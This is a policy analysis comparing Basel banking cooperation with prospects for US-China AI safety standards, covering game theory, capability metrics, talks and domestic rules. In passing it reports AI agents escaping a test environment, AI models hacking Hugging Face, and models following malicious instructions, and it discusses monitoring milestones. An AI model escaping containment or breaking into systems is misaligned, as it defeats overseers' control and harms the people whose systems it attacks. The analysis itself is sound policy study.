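AI is seen as much more important to national security than bank capital is. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that leadership in advanced AI is widely seen as critical to both national security and the economy, and that the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips for this reason. OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) similarly says that countries have a growing security stake in the most capable systems.

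In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed the concern with relative gains as a formula:

$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

Here V is a state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between the two payoffs. U is the outcome's value to the state, including the effect of that gap. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own payoff. If k is 1, falling one unit further behind its rival is as bad as losing one unit outright.

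Suppose two states have agreed on a safety standard for AI, and each now decides whether to comply or defect. The payoffs below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones:

| Outcome | Own payoff (V) | Rival's payoff (W) | Value to the state (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only this state defects | 3 | 0 | 3 + 3k |
| Only the rival defects | 0 | 3 | −3k |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

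A state that expects its rival to comply gets 4 by complying and 3 + 3k by defecting. It has no reason to defect as long as

$$4 \ge 3 + 3k, \quad \text{so} \quad k \le \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If both states cooperate, each gets 4. A state that defects alone gets only 3 but ends up well ahead of its rival, and k is the weight it puts on that lead. When k is 0.1, defecting is worth 3.3, so the agreement is stable. When k is 0.5, defecting is worth 4.5, so the state defects. Its rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 instead of 4.

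For bank capital, k is probably close to zero, because a sounder Chinese bank does not threaten the United States. That would help explain why American agencies did not block China's top grades in November 2019, during a trade war. For advanced AI, k could easily be above one third.

A concern with relative gains also makes trust harder. Complying alone is the worst outcome in the table, so even a state with a low k has to be fairly confident in its rival. If p is the probability that the rival complies, then complying is the better choice when

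$$p \ge \frac{1 + 3k}{2}$$

That means a state needs 50% confidence that its rival is complying at a k of 0, 65% at 0.1 and 95% at 0.3. A state that worries more about falling behind needs better evidence of compliance, but it is also less willing to let the rival's inspectors in. Ho and colleagues expect this problem in the most demanding agreements, where some states may refuse to join for fear that others will cheat in secret.

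The example covers a single decision, but states deal with each other for decades. If k is 1, a defector gains 2 in the first round, getting 6 instead of 4. If its rival then stops complying for good, the defector loses 3 in every later round, getting 1 instead of 4. A patient state would therefore comply even though it cares a lot about the gap. But this works only if the rival can detect the cheating, and if one round of successful cheating doesn't settle the contest.

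Both conditions are easier to meet in banking than in AI. A country that weakened its published capital rules would be easy to catch, and its banks would not gain a permanent advantage within a year. But some governments may come to believe that even a short lead in AI could be decisive, because AI systems can help build their successors and so extend the lead. A state that believed this would put little weight on the benefits of future cooperation.

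Supervisors have kept cooperating on capital rules even though finance also has security uses, such as sanctions. This doesn't show that AI rules would be as easy to share, because capital ratios play almost no part in sanctions. A well-capitalised Chinese bank might withstand sanctions slightly better, but it would still lose access to dollars.

The reply does show that rivals can discuss some subjects even in a field that matters greatly to security. The Basel Committee works on one such subject within finance. In AI, an equivalent might be keeping powerful models away from terrorists, since neither government gains much if the other fails at it.

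### Do higher stakes make agreement easier?

Two more hopeful replies are that some AI dangers are shared, and that high stakes make an agreement more valuable. The same game can test both. In each row of this table, a state that expects its rival to comply compares joint compliance with defecting alone:

| Change to the example | Each gets if both comply | Lone defector gets | Its partner gets | Stable if |
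|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 0 | k is at most 1/3 |
| All payoffs double | 8 | 6 | 0 | k is at most 1/3 |
| Joint compliance is worth more | 6 | 3 | 0 | k is at most 1 |
| Defection also does 2 of damage to each state | 4 | 1 | −2 | k is at most 1 |
| A lead is worth more | 4 | 5 | 0 | Never |

Higher stakes alone don't make an agreement more stable. If every payoff doubles, the temptation to defect doubles too, and the limit on k stays the same. An agreement becomes more stable if joint compliance becomes more valuable or if defecting hurts the defector, and less stable if the gain from getting ahead grows faster than the value of joint compliance. A more destructive race between two defectors would give both states more reason to negotiate, but it wouldn't change the condition in the table, because a state tempted to defect expects its rival to keep complying.

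So high stakes favour agreement only for some dangers. If one country's developers lost control of an AI system, or criminals used one of their models to make a contagious pathogen, that country would probably suffer along with everyone else. If it instead gained a better way to break into its rival's networks, most of the damage would fall on the rival. A single standard covering both kinds of danger would be only as stable as the part countries were more tempted to break.

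There is some evidence that the two governments see shared dangers. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents, from governments and companies, in their original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk category they tracked except privacy, and strong overlap on several points, including the lack of transparency to users.

This is evidence of what people in each country write, and much weaker evidence of what either government would give up. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and the United States has since rescinded an important American source, President Biden's executive order on AI. Companies wrote some of the others, and the researchers acknowledge that these do not fully represent national policy. Two governments can also describe a danger in the same words but disagree about how likely it is. A government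 confident that its own developers will stay in control would see little danger to itself in defecting.

Siddiqui and colleagues also cite a precedent that mattered more to national security than any bank rule. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security to prevent unintended detonations, so high security stakes don't rule out cooperation between rivals. But they cooperated on a narrow danger that neither side could gain from, and they kept competing over the weapons themselves. Shared danger is the most persuasive reply to the worry about relative gains, as long as the agreement is about as narrow as that one was.

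### Who would reward compliance?

Chinese banks wanted licences and investors abroad, and a reputation for strict regulation helped them get both. A Chinese AI developer may also want foreign customers, but a foreign government that fears spying or sabotage may keep it out even if China's rules are rated highly. The reward China might value most is access to advanced American chips. Washington withholds those chips to slow China's progress, so offering them in return for good safety rules would defeat that purpose.

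One objection is that governments can create a reward where the market doesn't offer one. Trager and colleagues propose that certified countries refuse both to import AI products from uncertified countries and to sell those countries inputs such as chips. A country that did not enforce these bans could lose its own certificate. Enforcement normally fails because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Under this rule, a government that wanted to stop enforcing would need many others to stop too. Ho and colleagues compare such import limits to states closing their airspace to flights from countries without aviation certification.

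Threatening to cut off access could work well on countries that depend on foreign technology or customers. It's less promising for China and the United States, which have large home markets and their own leading developers, and which other countries would find very expensive to cut off. The threat over audits worked because the United States controlled stock exchanges that Chinese companies wanted to use.

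Import bans on AI would also be harder to apply than bans on flights. Officials can see where an aircraft comes from. Trager and colleagues propose restricting goods whose supply chains contain uncertified AI, which could include a car if engineers used an uncertified model to design its brakes. Exporters would have to prove which models they had used, and their governments might suspect protectionism.

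A stronger objection is that the premise exaggerates the influence of foreign markets in banking. China seems to have exceeded the Basel minimum mainly for domestic reasons. Ho and colleagues similarly argue that many states that aren't full members of the FATF adopt its standards because they think the standards serve their own interests. If Chinese and American leaders want to prevent AI accidents at home, they will have a reason to regulate whether or not anyone rewards them. They may still want a common minimum so that their own companies don't lose ground to competitors under laxer rules.

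AI companies already complain about that kind of competition. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and it says this had "a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. Banks and their supervisors wanted Basel I for much the same reason. The lack of a foreign reward is therefore probably the least serious of the four differences.

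### A ratio for AI?

Governments have not found an AI equivalent of the capital ratio. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that 17 of the 20 define which AI models or systems their rules cover. Fifteen do so by written description or by the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea combine a definition with a numerical threshold.

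In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed log-perplexity, also called loss, as a number that AI companies could share. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

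Pachocki expects important new abilities to emerge as loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in monitoring AI. OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea a week later but, as Constantin notes, did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Basel has no formal penalty either, but it has agreed numbers, dates and reviewers.

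The first difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look lower. To see why, add up −ln(q) over a whole passage, and suppose two equally good models both get a total of 91:

| | Tokens in the passage | Loss per token |
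|---|---|---|
| Model A | 130 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 182 | 0.50 |

Model B would violate a limit of 0.68 and Model A would not, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference if both companies used the same passage. The Basel Committee dealt with a similar problem when it tightened the definition of common equity.

A deeper difficulty is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), released the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, but it describes a model only after the first stage of training. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns, among other things, to solve scientific problems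 and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game a limit on loss, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Chinese banks reacted similarly to the limit on loans as a share of deposits, by moving lending where it did not apply.

A capital ratio compares protection with risk, and even a perfect measure of an AI model's capability would cover at most the risk. Loss on text gives some indication of how powerful a model is, and so perhaps of how risky it is, but it doesn't measure the safeguards around the model. Pachocki's milestone is meant to fill this gap, and his example is a successor to current methods of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. But whether developers have reached such a milestone is a matter of judgement, and competitors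 may disagree.

Anthropic has proposed three other measurements: the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The oversight measurement comes closest to measuring protection. All three require information from inside the company, so they would be harder for a foreign government to check than a published rule.

Sharing even a single number can help rivals. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI thought carefully before publishing its scores because they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, published anyway. Rival governments would have more to lose, and each might suspect the other of reporting a harmless figure while training a stronger model.

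The best objection to this premise is that bank capital was not easy to measure either. The first risk weights were crude, and the Committee later had to add the output floor to correct banks' own estimates of risk. A shared number can be useful even while it is inaccurate. Many Basel rules contain no ratio, such as those on disclosure and on the conditions banks must meet before using their own risk models. An AI standard could likewise require tests, secure storage of AI models and accident reports.

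This objection succeeds, because governments could agree on procedures now and argue about measurement later. But they may have less time than the Basel Committee had. The Committee took 29 years to get from its first capital ratio to the output floor, and nine years after that most members still did not have all of final Basel III in force. Ho and colleagues observe that a frontier AI model can be outdated and widely available a year later. They suggest working with faster expert bodies, or starting with a small group of leading states when a risk is urgent. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a similar argument for using national AI safety institutes, which might write standards more quickly than the established international bodies but with less legitimacy. A small group would also face the problem that the Basel Committee had before 2009, when countries outside the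 Committee had to decide whether to follow standards they had not helped to write.

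## What have China and the United States accepted on AI so far?

By December 2026 China and the United States had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their leaders had also endorsed human control of AI in general terms. Neither government had accepted a common AI safety standard that it would have to write into law. These commitments require little, since a government can hold talks or endorse human control without changing its rules or disclosing records.

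### Statements about human control

The clearest commitment came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A White House statement recorded the agreement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The commitment doesn't cover AI that picks conventional targets, and neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command to check compliance. But each government can quote the other's written account of what was agreed.

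Xi and President Trump covered a wider range of AI issues in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 but left a weaker record of what they agreed. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" and gave no details. China's official summary had one line on AI, which was that the two countries should communicate more, prevent security risks from AI and keep it "always under human control" (quoted in Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

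Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account on television the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

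Bessent's two phrases also describe different commitments. The first would require a person to take part in any military decision that AI makes, which could include a single drone's choice of target, while the second would require a person only for "major" operations. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

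China may well accept the principle. Its representatives at the United Nations have urged caution over military AI to avoid miscalculation and arms races, according to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). But China could reject Bessent's version without contradicting its own summary of the meeting.

### Talks and an incident channel

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but produced no joint text. Official contact on AI safety then stopped for two years, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026).

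Talks resumed in September 2026, when Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue. That overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva, unless the ministry meant the first of a new series. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

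Later that week, during Xi's state visit, the governments agreed on a "communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Both governments published the agreement on AI, and the two texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match almost word for word. One difference is the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", or "SI", but the Chinese text uses "AI", as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The discrepancy is trivial, but it shows why an American account of what China accepted should be checked against a Chinese text.

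An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an American company's AI agent did the same to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick call could correct that, but only if the officials believed what they were told.

The channel reveals little because each government chooses what to report. It is also unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

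Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested a more ambitious sequence to the UN Security Council that week. Countries would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. The September agreement includes a two-country version of the alert system, but not the ban or the verification.

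Politics could easily disrupt these talks. Two days before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the meeting, he posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department), but two months later he was talking about joint guardrails.

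The choice of negotiators adds to the risk. Bessent handles AI incidents, tariffs and chip policy together, whereas keeping such issues separate probably helped to protect the Basel Committee's work. Looser chip controls were also among Xi's main requests when he came to Washington, so either side could be tempted to trade safety measures for economic concessions.

Before the September talks, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that discussions of safety could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argues that the talks must be kept separate from the economic contest because of such fears.

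### Technical bodies

China and the United States write some AI standards together, through a committee on AI run jointly by two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC. The American National Standards Institute provides the committee's secretariat, and the committee first met in Beijing in 2018. Countries vote through their national standards bodies.

The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assessing risks and assigning responsibility for them. Like a Basel standard, it has no legal force, but it is addressed to organisations, and private auditors certify those that follow it. The committee behind it doesn't grade countries' laws, and the standard doesn't limit how capable or dangerous a model may be. It is therefore good evidence that Chinese and American experts can agree on a technical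 text, but only weak evidence that their governments would accept one that constrained their leading developers.

Governments are more divided on testing advanced models. Ten members launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have tested models together to compare methods, which is different from reviewing one another's rules. China was not a founding member, and it set up its own counterpart to these institutes in February 2025. If Walter is right that learning was the main benefit of joining the Basel Committee, Chinese officials miss much of that benefit when other countries' experts develop tests without them.

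China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create it. Ten of the founders are African, 12 are Asian, and the others include Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Pakistan and Indonesia are among the Asian members. Neither the United States nor any other major Western democracy signed.

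WAICO's stated aims are broad. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists international cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented the organisation as an answer to calls from developing countries. Neither account mentions technical standards or any review of members' rules.

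China never built a rival to the Basel Committee, but WAICO makes rival AI standards more likely. WAICO could also give China more influence if it ever negotiates a common standard with the United States, much as the development banks it helped found gave it more influence in the IMF and the World Bank. Pakistan told the Security Council that measures taken "in the name of safety" must not become a way to deny countries technology, which Roytburg reads partly as a criticism of American chip controls.

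### Restrictions alongside the talks

Washington has continued to restrict Chinese AI while discussing AI safety. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced AI chip that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few.

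Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. He also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to hack computers. Both statements can be true, but together they show the limits of the comparison with banking, where American supervisors had no policy of keeping Chinese banks weak.

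The two countries are also in dispute over copying. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, for example by asking the stronger model a huge number of questions and training the other to give similar answers.

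*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

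This dispute makes outside review harder. Testing a model, like copying it, involves asking it many questions and recording the answers, so an American developer that suspects Chinese companies of copying will hesitate to give Chinese testers access. Testing needs far fewer answers than training does, so a cap on questions would reduce the risk. The Basel reviewers never faced this problem, because a country loses nothing if someone copies its bank rules.

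### Rules that a reviewer could already read

Both countries have public rules that foreign experts could compare without entering a laboratory. In the United States, state laws come closest to a safety standard. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the laws of New York, California and Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI.

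| Rules | Start | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Security assessment and filing with regulators for public services that could influence opinion |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
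| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two states, with independent audits from 2028 |

Some of these requirements are as definite as a bank rule. A reviewer could easily confirm that New York gives a developer three days to report a critical incident and California gives 15. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, is also specific. It lists 31 risks and requires a model to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 questions.

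But the two sets of rules deal largely with different dangers. The first category of danger in the Chinese document is content that violates "core socialist values", while the American laws focus on serious accidents and misuse involving the most advanced models. A Basel team could grade China because China and the reviewers' countries had agreed on the text beforehand. Without an agreed text, a reviewer could describe how New York's law differs from China's measures but could not call either "compliant".

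China's AI Safety Governance Framework is closer in subject to the American laws. The first version, in 2024, already discussed loss of control, in which AI systems escape human authority. The third, released in September 2026, covers it more explicitly and warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). But the framework is a policy document, and the Basel reviewers accepted only binding rules, so a reviewer who applied the same test would have to leave it out. That may change, because Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation on the whole life cycle of AI systems.

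A review of American rules would have a different gap. The three laws are state laws, but the federal government would negotiate with China, and it could hardly promise that New York would amend its law after a poor grade.

### Do Chinese leaders worry about losing control?

A common standard on loss of control would be easier to reach if Chinese leaders feared it for their own reasons. The evidence that they do is mixed but has recently become stronger. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks that put threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyber threats second. The essay did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*. The same week, China dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering".

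The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) nevertheless reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

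Officials can learn from an essay in *Qiushi* which concerns are acceptable to raise, but the essay doesn't commit the government to anything. It is still better evidence than the 2024 documents that Siddiqui and colleagues compared, because it is more recent and comes from the party itself. Chinese leaders also have little reason to tolerate AI systems that nobody controls, because the party wants to control society.

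### Letting outsiders look

Companies have gone further than governments in opening themselves to review. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Several leading Chinese companies have since done more. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of severe risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

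This is a limited form of outside review. The companies volunteered, and DeepSeek commissioned its own reviewer, whereas the Chinese audit firms that the PCAOB inspected could not choose their inspector. No foreign government took part. DeepSeek is also one of the companies that American agencies accuse of copying, so American officials may put little trust in its safety tests.

Foreigners can test many Chinese models without permission because Chinese developers often release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Developers have promoted this partly on the grounds that security teams can then inspect the model. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

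An American agency has already published a harsh assessment of Chinese AI. But unlike in the Basel reviews, China didn't agree to the test, had no role in approving the result and had no chance to correct problems before publication. Open weights also give outsiders no access to models that developers keep closed, such as the more powerful version of Alibaba's latest model.

### Which parts of the Basel system exist for AI?

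| Part of the Basel system | Closest equivalent between China and the United States |
|---|---|
| Regular meetings of technical officials | A dialogue agreed in September 2026, led by senior political officials |
| An agreed text for governments to write into law | None; the shared ISO/IEC standards are voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations |
| A common measure with a minimum | None |
| Public domestic rules | Both countries have them, but they wrote them separately |
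| Reports on how far each member has adopted the standard | None |
| Peer review with published grades | None |

Until China and the United States agree on a text, they have nothing to report progress on and a reviewer has no standard to apply. The Basel Committee also started with the text, publishing capital standards for 24 years before it set up its peer review programme.

No public record shows either government inviting foreign officials to grade its AI rules, or refusing such a request from the other. Whether either would accept even a review of its published rules is therefore untested.
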